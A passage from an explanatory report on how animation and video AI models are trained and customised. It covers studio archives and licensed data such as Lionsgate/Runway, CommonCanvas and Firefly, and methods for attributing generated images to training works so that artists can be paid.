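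The two views may conflict less than they seem. ToonCrafter receives both the first and last frames, so an animator has already drawn the extreme poses, and ordinary motion may be enough to connect them. AniMatrix usually receives only the first frame and has to generate the rest. It also learned from over 20 times as many clips, which may be enough to change the motion a model produces without damaging the model.

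General models have improved too. *AnimationBench* (2026) tests them on animation principles, mostly by having another model answer yes-or-no questions about each clip. For squash and stretch, the way a bouncing character flattens and lengthens, Wan 2.2 scored 50.94, an earlier Seedance model 76.91 and Seedance 2.0 79.54. The Tencent team did not compare AniMatrix with Seedance 2.0, so AniMatrix's lead over general models may have shrunk. These scores do not show whether a model needs cartoons in its training data, since general models may have trained on plenty of them. The benchmark also leaves out timing, which its developers consider too dependent on style and context to score.

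### Two drawings at K&K Design

Senior animators usually draw the key poses, and assistants draw the frames between them, a step called in-betweening. K&K Design, a six-person studio in Nagoya, gives much of this work to AI. According to Cartoon Brew, an animator supplies the first and last drawings of a movement, with written instructions for the character and the camera. The software generates the poses in between, and animators then correct the rough parts and smooth the movement.

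The studio's Hiroshi Kawakami says in *Why Japan's animation industry has embraced AI* (Lee, 2025) that a five-second clip that would take a week by hand now takes less than a day. Cartoon Brew quotes him as saying four or five hours, compared with a week to ten days. These are the studio's own estimates, and neither article describes a side-by-side test.

The saving is larger than in-betweening alone could explain. Cardoso, Banterle and colleagues surveyed 17 professional animators for *Re:Draw* (2024), who said in-betweening took 19% of the time spent on a shot, key drawings 41% and cleaning up the lines 24.8%. If in-betweening took no time, a ten-day job would still take about eight days. K&K Design's software must be replacing other work too, and Lee reports that it also helps with colouring and backgrounds.

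It probably replaces some key drawings as well. A five-second shot on twos has 60 drawings, so if an animator supplies two, the software has to produce the equivalent of 58. *Adaptive Interpolation-Synthesis for Motion In-Betweening on Keyframe-Based Animation* (Raël, Boucher and Lhermitte, 2026) makes a useful distinction, although it deals with posed character models and not drawings. An animator doing in-betweens normally decides how a short movement unfolds, while a program that fills a long gap also has to decide what happens in it. With only two drawings for five seconds, the software makes many acting choices that a key animator would otherwise make, within the limits of the written instructions.

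The drawings supply the character's design and the two poses. Lee reports that K&K Design uses a customised version of Stable Diffusion, but neither article identifies the pictures used to customise it. Cartoon Brew describes the software as apparently proprietary and suggests that it may avoid the copyright problems of commercial tools, but that does not follow if the studio adapted a model trained on other people's pictures. Stable Diffusion makes still images, so the movement must depend on an additional method or program. K&K Design uses several AI programs, and the articles do not identify which one generates the in-betweens.

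### What the base model still supplies

Some developers keep the base model's motion. In *ToonComposer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the general model Wan 2.1 to make coloured animation from as little as one coloured frame and one sketch. Wan handles appearance and motion in the same layers, so they could not just keep the motion layers unchanged during training, as Xing and colleagues had. Instead, they added an adapter that compares patches only within the same frame, so that it learns the look of cartoons while the original layers continue to handle movement over time. Much of the motion in the resulting animation, such as a character turning or walking, therefore comes from what Wan learned before the adapter was added.

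The base model also affects systems whose developers try to change its motion. Jiang and colleagues found that AniSora made better 3D animation than 2D, although 2D clips made up 85% of its animation data. They suggest that 3D animation follows physical laws more consistently and so benefits more from the real-world video in the base model's training. The AniMatrix team left Wan's text encoder and the part that compresses and rebuilds frames unchanged. They acknowledge that even after training on anime, AniMatrix still tends towards the even motion of its base model, which weakens the holds and sudden accents that animators use.

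## Models built on a studio's archive or on licensed work

The cartoon video models described so far all started from general models trained on other people's footage. A studio that wanted to avoid this by training only on its own library would almost certainly have too few drawings, even if it owned thousands of films. Some developers have tried to build a general model from licensed pictures alone, which is possible with some loss of quality.

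### Lionsgate and Runway

In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind the *John Wick* and *Hunger Games* films, agreed to let the AI video company Runway train a model on its catalogue. Meyer (2024), in *AI video startup Runway scores a first-of-its-kind deal*, reported that Lionsgate would use the model first for storyboards and later for effects such as explosions. Lionsgate would supply all the data for the custom model and would be its only user for the time being. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, compared the model to a physical studio that its owner can rent out, and said other filmmakers might use it one day.

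A year later, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported that the project was in difficulty. Lionsgate's vice chairman, Michael Burns, had recently boasted that AI could turn one of the studio's action franchises into an anime in three hours. Two people familiar with the project said that a single custom model, built on a library of just over 20,000 film and television titles, could not support a project that ambitious. An unnamed source said that "the Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model" and that Disney's was too small as well.

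Lionsgate disputed that the project had stalled. It told TheWrap that its AI work was continuing as planned, that the Runway deal was not exclusive, and that it would use tools from several companies before and after filming. Runway did not comment.

Besides size, rights were also a problem. Lionsgate owns its films, but actors, writers and directors may hold separate rights in parts of them, such as an actor's face. A lawyer interviewed for the article thought studio lawyers were probably asking for permission first, to be safe. Even a studio's own archive may therefore contain material it cannot freely use for training.

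### How large a film library is

Whether 20,000 titles is a small number depends on what one counts. A 100-minute film at 24 frames a second has 144,000 frames, but the frames within a shot usually show nearly the same thing. To show the scale, the table below uses rough guesses of about 1,000 shots and about 100 clearly different characters and places per film. It also treats every title as a 100-minute film, although a television title could be much shorter, or much longer if a whole series counts as one title.

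| | One film | 60 animated features | 20,000 titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 1.7 hours | 100 hours | 33,000 hours |
| Frames | 144,000 | 8.6 million | 2.9 billion |
| Shots | 1,000 | 60,000 | 20 million |
| Different characters and places | 100 | 6,000 | 2 million |

The Lionsgate library has almost six frames for every one of the 500 million images that Kandinsky Lab used for pre-training, but only one shot for every 25 images and one distinct character or place for every 250. The last comparison exaggerates the gap, because a web crawl also contains many pictures of the same things. Even so, the frame count is the least useful of the three, since after a hundred frames of a man sitting in a car, a model learns little from the next hundred.

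For a video model, the better comparison is with other collections of footage. The general model behind ToonCrafter was trained on about 10 million live-action clips and the one behind AniSora on 35 million, so the library's 20 million shots fall between the two. Adobe says it trained its second Firefly video model on between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video, a range that includes the library's 33,000. Black Forest Labs used over 1 million hours for FLUX 3, at least 30 times as much as the library holds. Lionsgate could probably train some kind of video model from scratch, but with far less footage than was used for some current commercial models.

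Filtering would shrink the library further. The Tencent team that built AniMatrix kept 4% of its anime clips for the first stage of training. If Lionsgate's engineers were as strict, they would keep about 800,000 shots.

*CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tested how many pictures a still-image model needs by training versions of Stable Diffusion 2 on random samples of LAION images. Models trained on 10 million images scored about as well on FID and a similar measure as one trained on 1.1 billion, and scores got worse only when the sample fell to about 1 million. According to Open Future's *PD12M* (2024), the makers of Public Domain 12M also consider 12.4 million images enough to train a base model. One frame from each of Lionsgate's 20 million shots would provide more images than either the 10 million sample or Public Domain 12M.

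That doesn't mean the library would work as well. A random sample of the web includes insects, maps, shoes and kitchens, while film frames mostly show people in rooms and streets. FID can also miss the loss of rare subjects and styles. Taking 10 million images at random from 1.1 billion would leave about 1,900 of the 213,000 van Gogh images that Verma and colleagues counted, enough for a model to imitate his style. An illustrator with 5,000 images would be left with about 45, well below the 112 or more that Verma's team thought necessary, and the FID score would hardly change.

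The sixty animated features, by contrast, contain 60,000 shots, far below the level at which the scores got worse, and most of those shots show the same few hundred characters. An animation studio with an archive of that size could not expect to train a good general model on it from scratch. These figures do not show whether the source's remark about Disney is correct, because Disney's full catalogue includes Marvel and Star Wars and is much larger than its drawn films.

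### What the "too small" remark can establish

The remark comes from one unnamed person, includes no test results, and leaves "create a model" undefined. If the phrase means training a competitive video model only on the Lionsgate library, the arithmetic mostly supports the remark.

But Lionsgate and Runway had apparently not planned to do that. TheWrap describes the custom model as a variant of Runway's main one, which had already been trained on other material. (Meyer notes that in 2024 the news site 404 Media accused Runway of training on popular YouTube videos without permission.) Developers can fine-tune an existing model on a few dozen pictures, so 20,000 titles are enough to fine-tune one.

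More plausibly, the fine-tuned model could not produce the range of shots a feature film needs. An AI expert told TheWrap that a model needs as much data as possible to get muscles, physics and lighting right, but that models with far more data, such as Google's Veo 3, still had trouble with lip movements and muscles. If the expert is right, a bigger archive would not have saved the project in 2025, because even the general models were not good enough. Video models have improved since then, so the remark is not evidence of what a studio could do with one now.

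The library's variety was probably a problem too. Fine-tuning works best when the examples share something the base model lacks, such as one painter's brushwork. *Twilight* and *John Wick* share little except that they look like films, and a general video model can already produce that look. Lionsgate might have got more from a model fine-tuned on the sets and lighting of one franchise than from one trained on everything it owned.

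### A short film made from one designer's paintings

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors* (2026) is an animated short about Ada, a young woman whose noisy neighbours keep her awake until she begins to hallucinate. Connie He, who previously worked at Pixar, directed it with a team of animators and Google DeepMind researchers. The production designer, Yingzong Xin, designed Ada and painted the concept art, including rough, brightly coloured paintings for the hallucinations.

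The researchers fine-tuned Veo, Google's video model, and Imagen, its image model, on "just a few example images", according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*, which gives no exact number. The account also includes two comparisons that help separate what the paintings, the animators and the base models each contributed.

In the first, the team gave the fine-tuned Veo only a text prompt. The character looked like Ada, but her movements were random and often bizarre. The model had learned her appearance from the paintings, but neither the paintings nor the prompt could specify the timing of a facial expression or the rhythm of sleepy typing.

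The animators supplied the movement by making rough versions of the shots. Some posed simple 3D figures in the animation program Maya, and others drew in TVPaint, a 2D animation program. The fine-tuned models then turned this rough animation into finished pictures. The team could adjust how closely a model followed the movement in the rough version. For at least one drawn scene, a researcher used Imagen to convert the animation frame by frame.

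The second comparison involved a howling dog that Ada hallucinates. The team had the ordinary version of Veo animate one of Xin's paintings, but the result looked too much like a photograph. The ordinary version could already make a dog move, and fine-tuning brought the result closer to the painted style.

Google reports that the researchers were surprised by how much Veo learned from the paintings, including two-point perspective, a way of drawing objects so that their edges recede towards two points on the horizon. The perspective is weak evidence of learning from the paintings, because a model trained on a large amount of ordinary footage could already have learned how buildings and rooms recede. Ada's hair is better evidence. In Xin's design, her bun and the puff of hair at the front must always show in her outline and never cover her face. No solid 3D model can follow that rule from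 every angle. The fine-tuned Veo kept the outline correct by shifting the shapes smoothly as her head turned. It must have learned the rule for Ada from her pictures, although it may have learned from other cartoons in its training data that hair can behave this way.

Nobody tried making the film with a model trained only on Xin's paintings. Such a model would probably have reproduced the paintings, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks did with small sets of photographs.

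The film also took a lot of work after the models had run. No finished shot came from a single generation. The team reviewed shots every day, painted corrections over frames, and marked regions for a model to redo, such as a spot where Ada needed an extra tuft of hair. In No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short*, He says that the goal "was never to save time". The film is good evidence that a few drawings can set the look of a short when experts control the rest, but it doesn't show that a studio could make such a short for less money. Both accounts come from people who worked on the film.

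### What "trained on our art" usually covers

Xin's paintings shaped the film's look, and Veo's much larger training data allowed the model to apply that look to a moving figure. In their announcements, companies tend to mention only the training on an artist's work.

Adobe (2026) announced in June that it was building models for Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs Disney's theme parks, through a service called Firefly Foundry. One model turns rough sketches into finished concept art, another draws characters and settings from series such as *Frozen*, *Moana* and *Cars*, and a third turns flat designs into 3D prototypes. Adobe describes the models as "built on Imagineering's own design catalog", but it also says in the announcement that such models can be built on top of its general Firefly models. Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026) describes the service more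 plainly as a combination of Adobe's models and Disney's characters.

In November 2026 the two companies extended this to a multi-year partnership across Disney's businesses. Imagineering was already using the sketch tool by then (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) described the planned models as "trained on Disney IP". If Adobe builds them on top of Firefly, that phrase covers only the last round of training and omits Firefly's original training.

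Studios work this way because fine-tuning costs much less than the first round of training. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an archive of 10,000 drawings, using each one 20 times. That makes 200,000 training examples, or 0.04% of a single pass over 500 million images. They still have a large effect on how the output looks, because they come last and all push the model towards the same line and colour. They have much less effect on whether the model can draw a bridge or a horse.

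The base model may also have learned from a lot of other people's art. Ren and colleagues built a model trained only on photos that could still take on an artist's style, but most studios use ordinary base models.

A studio can truthfully say that its whole system was trained on its own pictures only if every component was, and a drawn archive is too small for that. The next best option is to start from a base model whose training images were all used with permission.

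### CommonCanvas

The most thoroughly documented base model of this kind is CommonCanvas, which Gokaslan and colleagues trained on pictures with Creative Commons licences. These are standard licences that let the public reuse a work on certain conditions. The researchers started with a list of 100 million items from the photo-sharing site Flickr and downloaded the images again at higher resolution. After they removed pictures whose licences forbid altered versions, 67.0 million images remained, of which 26.2 million also allowed commercial use.

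Fewer than a third of the images had any text attached, and often it was only a title or a web address, so the researchers used a model called BLIP-2 to write captions for all of them. BLIP-2 was trained on 400 million LAION images, and the text encoder in CommonCanvas was also trained on LAION. The network that generates images was trained only on licensed pictures, but these two models were trained on unlicensed material from the web. Gokaslan and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that BLIP-2 passes on only short descriptions, which do not contain the pictures it was trained on.

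When people chose between two images for the same prompt, they preferred the smaller CommonCanvas models to Stable Diffusion 2 about 37% and 38% of the time. A larger version did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, so licensed data was enough to match a widely used model from 2022 with a drawing network three times the size (2.6 billion parameters instead of 865 million). The CommonCanvas models were weaker at faces and paintings, and the Flickr collection was already about ten years old.

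The machine-written captions had the useful side effect of making some well-known characters harder to reproduce. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as a black and white cartoon dog with black ears, without naming him. When the researchers used that caption as a prompt, CommonCanvas drew a dog that looked nothing like Snoopy. A small CommonCanvas model also failed to draw Elsa when prompted with "elsa from frozen", while Stable Diffusion 2 produced a recognisable version.

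CommonCanvas still sometimes drew figures close to Elsa and Indiana Jones when given prompts that hinted at them, such as "ice princess" or an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora. The researchers judged that its pictures differed more from the characters than Stable Diffusion 2's did, but they based this on examples and did not measure how often close resemblances occurred.

The results from a larger version, CommonCanvas-XL-C, were less reassuring. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* showed it drawing Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and, from his name alone, SpongeBob SquarePants. The paper treats the SpongeBob result as a case of a model producing a character absent from its training data. That conclusion is doubtful, because one of the SpongeBob pictures in the same figure is labelled as coming from the dataset. The text encoder may also have helped,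 since it had learned from web captions which words tend to appear with the name.

A Flickr user can license a photograph of a SpongeBob toy without owning the rights to the character, so a developer who checks the licence of every training image can still produce a model that draws protected characters.

### Adobe Firefly and Moonvalley's Marey

Adobe makes a similar claim for Firefly, a commercial product. *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes Firefly as trained on licensed and public-domain material. Adobe's public summary for the second Firefly video model reports no web crawling.

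Most of the evidence for this comes from Adobe itself. Gokaslan and colleagues listed their sources in enough detail for other researchers to search them for SpongeBob. Adobe's summary gives only categories and broad size ranges, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way.

The training data also includes output from Adobe's own Firefly Image Model 5. If that model learned only from licensed work, its output adds no unlicensed pictures, but anyone relying on the claim has to trust Adobe's account of both models.

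Protected characters could still appear in Firefly's output for the same reason they appear in CommonCanvas's. A stock photograph of a parade may include someone dressed as Elsa, unless Adobe removed such pictures. The purpose of the Disney models is to draw characters that Disney owns, and Disney wants them drawn accurately.

Moonvalley, an AI video company, says it trained its model Marey only on licensed footage. Like Adobe's claim, this rests on the developer's own account. Even if it is true, Marey could still have learned characters from posters, toys and costumes that appear in the licensed footage.

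### Anime Chain's plan

A Japanese group called the Anime Chain Preparatory Committee planned a stricter approach, according to the blockchain news site CoinGeek. Its anime model would be "rebuilt from the foundation model" using only material whose rights holders had agreed to take part. The group hoped to avoid the hidden initial training that most studio models have.

The plan had three stages. The group would first bring creators and companies together to agree on rules for using AI-generated material and sharing revenue. It would then train the base model, and finally bring in more creators and spread control of the project among its members. It also planned to record the training data and keyframes on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to change.

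Such a ledger could show that a studio had registered a drawing on a certain date, which would help divide the revenue. It could not show that the developers had used only registered work, because nobody would register a drawing they were not supposed to have. It also could not show that the person who registered a drawing owned the rights to it.

The larger obstacle is getting enough pictures. If each illustrator contributed 500, the group would need 20,000 illustrators to reach 10 million, the smallest sample on which Gokaslan and colleagues' scores held up. Studios could contribute whole series, but many of those frames would be nearly identical. The group could add licensed photographs to reach the total and rely on the drawings for style. CoinGeek describes a plan, so its account is not evidence that a base model trained on opt-in anime works.

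### Disney's licence to OpenAI

A contract can grant permission to generate a character without granting permission to train on pictures of it. In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. Users would also be able to make images of the same characters in ChatGPT. The licence covered costumes, props and settings, but not actors' faces or voices. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI, once the companies had settled the final contracts.

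The announcement did not mention training, and later reports contradict each other. The radio station 92.9 The Wave reported that the deal barred OpenAI from training its models on Disney content. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the deal let OpenAI train Sora on the characters. Both versions are technically possible. General image models can already draw many famous characters by name, so a company may only need permission to stop blocking them.

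The deal did not last long enough to settle the question. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the two companies were ending their partnership. Disney was to receive warrants (rights to buy shares) instead of a cash fee for the licence. Lang later reported that no money had changed hands. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision and would keep working with AI platforms.

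Disney then looked for other ways to get fans' videos onto its streaming service. In August, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026) reported that Disney had turned to TikTok for shorts featuring its characters. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was considering bringing the video model back. By then Disney had moved towards Adobe and custom models for its employees in its own use of generative AI.

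## Tracing an output back to the works behind it

Data attribution means estimating how much each training image affected a particular output. Researchers can check these estimates for small models by retraining the model. They can also make estimates for large models but cannot check them in the same way, which matters because several groups have proposed paying artists based on such estimates.

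### What counts as a contribution

Researchers usually define contribution by asking how an output would change if certain works had been absent from training. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, measure this by comparing two pictures. With some symbols changed, the comparison is

$$\Delta_S = d\left(G_{\theta}(\epsilon,c),\ G_{\theta_{-S}}(\epsilon,c)\right)$$

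Here $G_\theta(\epsilon,c)$ is the picture that the full model makes from starting noise $\epsilon$ and caption $c$, $\theta_{-S}$ are the parameters of a model trained from scratch without the works in the set $S$, and $d$ measures how different the two models' pictures are. Both models must start from the same noise, or the noise could cause the difference. The set $S$ can be one drawing, everything by one artist or every drawing in the corpus.

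Applying this definition directly to a large model would take too much computation. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 processor hours to train, so retraining it without each of 258 artists in turn would take almost 39 million hours. That would test only one artist at a time, and testing every combination of just 20 artists would require training more than a million models.

### Searching for similar pictures

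The substitute that takes the least computation is to look for training images that resemble the output. Software can compare whole images using CLIP or the network DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares small patches instead, using formulas like Kamb and Ganguli's, and doesn't require access to the model.

According to the same paper, comparing whole-image features often works poorly because it ignores how the model behaves. A similarity search would return the same training images even if a person, rather than the model, had made the picture.

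### Influence functions

Influence functions do take account of the model. They estimate how its parameters would shift if one training image counted slightly less, then extend that estimate to removing the image altogether. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this older statistical technique to neural networks. Under their formula, removing a training image $z$ changes the model's error on an output $y$ by about

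$$I(z,y)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(y)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

where $n$ is the number of training images and $L$ is the model's error on a picture. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how that error changes as each parameter changes. $H$, the Hessian, is a table describing how sharply the average training error curves around the current parameters. If $I$ is positive, the model would handle the output worse without $z$, so $z$ contributed to it.

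Consider a "model" with a single parameter $\theta$, which guesses that every picture has brightness $\theta$. Its error on a picture of brightness $z$ is $(\theta-z)^2$, so the gradient is $2(\theta-z)$ and $H$ is 2. One artist supplied 50 training pictures of brightness 0.9, and other people supplied 50 of brightness 0.1. The best value of $\theta$ is 0.5. For an output of brightness 0.7, the influence of one bright picture is

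$$I=\frac{1}{100}\times(-0.4)\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-0.8)=0.0016$$

Retraining this model without one bright picture takes one line of arithmetic. $\theta$ falls to about 0.496, and the error on the output rises from 0.0400 to 0.0416, as the formula predicted. A dark picture scores −0.0016 because removing it would bring $\theta$ closer to the output.

Koh and Liang found a similarly close match between predicted and actual changes for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Predicting these changes is much harder for image generators. A network with 865 million parameters, the size of the one in Stable Diffusion 2, has a Hessian with about 750 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. One method, TRAK, also uses random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. A variant called D-TRAK works better for unknown reasons, even though it replaces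 the model's real error function with one that the theory does not justify.

In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024), Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues derived a Hessian approximation suited to diffusion models. They showed that the earlier methods amount to different choices within the same formula, and that their own choices better predicted the effects of retraining.

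### Testing on customised models

To judge these methods, researchers need outputs whose sources they already know. Wang, Efros and colleagues made such outputs for *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023). They customised copies of Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning each one on a single photograph of an object or a handful of pictures in one style, then generated new pictures from each copy. The added examples must have influenced those pictures. The researchers made more than 18,000 customised models and over 4 million pictures this way.

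They then mixed the examples with a million LAION images and tested how well similarity searches could find them. Depending on the network, the searches put between 19% and 55% of the object examples in their top ten, but only 17% to 23% of the style examples. Picking ten images at random would find about one in 100,000. A network designed to describe style did worse than several general-purpose ones, even on styles. Training the networks on the customised pictures improved the results.

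This test is easier than tracing an ordinary output, because customisation gives a few examples an unusually large effect. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on 1,000 unrelated images, a good score on the original test predicted performance less reliably. The base model's training images also influenced every picture, but the test counts only the added examples as correct.

### Unlearning the output

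In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues took a different approach, which was to make the model forget the generated picture and then check which training images it had forgotten as well. They first changed the parameters to raise the error on the output $y$:

$$\theta'=\theta+\frac{\alpha}{n}F^{-1}\nabla L(y,\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much the rest of the training data depends on each parameter, and dividing by it protects what the model knows about other things. Each training image then gets a score equal to the rise in its own error:

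$$\tau(z)=L(z,\theta')-L(z,\theta)$$

For a very small step, this is the influence formula again, with $F$ in place of $H$ and a different scale. The researchers need to unlearn only the output, rather than every training image separately, which makes a more careful approximation practical.

They also ran the direct test on a small scale, using 110 outputs from a model trained on about 118,000 captioned photographs. For each output and each attribution method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that the method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much its error on the output rose. A larger rise means the method found images that mattered more.

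*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with an improved version of unlearning and a much faster method, which trains a similarity search to reproduce the rankings from unlearning.

| Method | Time per output | Storage | Error rise, 500 removed (×10⁻³) | Error rise, 4,000 removed (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |
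| CLIP image similarity | 0.01 seconds | 0.2 GB | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| DINO image similarity | 0.01 seconds | 0.4 GB | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Similarity trained on unlearning | 0.02 seconds | 0.4 GB | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Removing 4,000 random images had no more effect than removing 500, so the 3.5 probably reflects differences between any two training runs. Removing the images picked by any of the methods had a larger effect. With 4,000 images removed, simple DINO similarity had a larger effect than TRAK. Resemblance is therefore a useful clue, though unlearning found more influential images.

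Unlearning takes longer the more training images there are. At the same rate per image, tracing one picture through LAION-400M's 400 million images would take more than ten months on one processor. The fast method can search a collection that large, but Wang and colleagues could test it on Stable Diffusion only by comparing its rankings with those from unlearning. If unlearning produces wrong rankings for a model of that size, the fast method's rankings will be wrong in the same way.

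### Photographs behind a Matisse-style picture

Ren and colleagues' work with a photo-only model shows that ranking possible sources by similarity can mislead. They used the similarity method from the 2023 customisation study to search for the sources of stylised pictures among both the original photographs and the paintings used to train the adapter. For a Picasso-style picture, the top five matches were all Picasso paintings, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, photographs ranked above the paintings.

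The researchers suggest that photographs may already contain the foundations of visual style. The ranking is weak evidence for this because the method, which they acknowledge is approximate, is worse at finding sources of style than sources of objects. The search also covered about nine million photographs and at most a few dozen paintings, so it was likely to find a photograph with a similar layout.

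The model had no recognisable artistic style without the paintings, so they were necessary for the Matisse look even though photographs ranked first. A single score for the whole picture cannot separate the scene from the brushwork.

### Why one work's contribution shrinks

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found a way to remove a source's influence exactly without retraining. They trained a group of networks, usually 22, each on about half of the sources, and averaged their noise predictions. To remove one source, they switched off every network that had trained on it. Each source had its own combination of networks, so at least one of the remaining networks had trained on each other source.

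They first checked the approach against real retraining with 384 small images. For each of 1,024 outputs, they listed the eight training images that looked most similar to it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists usually had no image in common, even with so few images to choose from. They shared at least one image for 283 outputs with retraining and 272 with networks switched off, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

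The gap between a training image's resemblance to an output and its effect on that output widened in larger collections. In a set of 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a training image that looked almost identical to an output could make no visible difference, because the model had learned the same shapes from thousands of other digits. For the same reason, two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can draw nearly the same face.

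The largest effect of removing any single source fell steadily as the training set grew. In a separate test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs did not change by a single pixel, whichever source the researchers removed. Dai and Gifford call such pictures unattributable. Their trend suggests that with 100 million training images, removing any one source would make no perceptible difference to a typical output. Their largest collection had 162,770 images, so this is a long extrapolation, and it would not apply to a picture the model had memorised.

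### Removing one artist and removing all artists

Artists can have a large effect on a model as a group even if each has a small effect alone. Suppose the training data includes work by only two watercolour painters, and either one's work is enough to teach the model watercolour. A test that removes one painter at a time gives neither any credit, because the model can still paint in watercolour, but it would lose that ability if a developer removed both.

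Adding up individual scores does not solve the problem. In the brightness example, the scores of the artist's 50 bright pictures add up to 0.08, but removing all 50 would lower $\theta$ to 0.1 and raise the error on the output by 0.32, four times as much. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that summed estimates for large groups often had large errors but tended to rank the groups in roughly the right order. They also showed theoretically that the ranking can be wrong.

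The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit more sensibly. It averages what artist $i$ adds to every possible group $S$ of the other artists:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of artists and $v(S)$ is the value of a model trained only on the works of group $S$. If being able to paint watercolours is worth 1, each of the two painters gets one half, and a thousand interchangeable painters would get a thousandth each.

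Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, applied this to 258 Post-Impressionist artists whose 5,000 paintings they had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured a group's value by the average beauty score that a program gave the model's pictures. Training a model for every group was impossible, so they sampled 700 groups and imitated a model trained on each by prompting the full model with only those artists' names. They then used the results to train a second program to predict a group's score from its members.

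To check the estimates, the researchers fine-tuned real models on the work of random halves of the artists. The predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of 0.39. Removing one artist at a time gave a correlation of about zero, and the similarity and gradient methods ranged from −0.09 to 0.07. Those methods are designed to find images that affect the output or the model's error, so there was no particular reason to expect them to predict beauty scores. An artist's measured contribution therefore depends heavily on what the researchers decide to value.

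The shortcut also assumes that the model would draw like Cézanne in the same way if it had never trained on the other artists. This leaves out much of what a model learns from artists' works in combination. Some artists also had negative value. The average score rose by 3.6% when the researchers left out the lowest-ranked fifth. It is unclear how a negative share should be handled in a payment scheme.

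### Paying artists by attributed share

Whether or not developers owe artists payment, a scheme that pays by contribution has to measure it. *Content ARCs* (2025) proposes using attribution to find the training items that most influenced a picture and paying their creators. It acknowledges that Shapley values, one way to measure contribution, do not scale to billions of items.

The sums would also be tiny. Online services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, according to Wang and colleagues. If a service divided 2 cents of that equally among the 500 most influential images, each would earn 0.004 cents. An artist with one image among the 500 each time would earn a dollar after 25,000 pictures. Unequal shares would be harder to calculate with the fast method, because it learns only how the images rank, not how much more one mattered than the next.

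Some recent proposals come from music. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) suggests measuring the contribution of a creator's whole catalogue and choosing the type of contract based on how precise that measurement is. This is more realistic than pricing each song. A similar scheme for illustrators would at least base each payment on the whole body of work of the artist receiving it, but it would still have to deal with artists whose work overlaps.

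*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) avoids much of the estimation by recording which music a system uses as input for each new piece. The researchers also checked the outputs for copies of training tracks that were not in those records. They found few, but still warn against relying on the records without checking them. An image service could similarly record which artist's adapter or reference picture a user chose, but payments based on those records would not compensate the artists whose work trained the base model.

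Developers may also be able to lower the payments without breaking the rules. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 of them by authors who were to be paid. By training it further on those 15 books and making it unlearn the five free ones, they cut the paid authors' share under TRAK from 72 cents in the dollar to 26. The model became less accurate but still imitated the authors' styles. The researchers attribute the fall to the book's gradients, which are small once a model has learned the book well, so TRAK gives it less credit. The same weakness could affect gradient-based payments for pictures, though nobody has shown this for an image model.

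A simpler arrangement is to pay people for the use of their work as training data. According to *Who Owns the Output?* (2025), Shutterstock gives contributors 20% of the revenue from licensing their images for AI training and lets them opt out. The company needs to know which images it licensed, but not how a model used them. But an image with a large effect on the model may earn no more than one with almost none.

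Measuring each artist's share is most practical for a small adapter trained on work by a known group of artists. In one of Lu and colleagues' experiments, training and testing an adapter took about 105 minutes per group. At that rate, a company with 30 artists could retrain the adapter without each artist in turn and measure the effects in a little over two days. It would also have to test leaving out combinations of artists, because those with similar styles would otherwise appear to have contributed almost nothing.

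## Whether human-drawn images train a model better than machine-made ones

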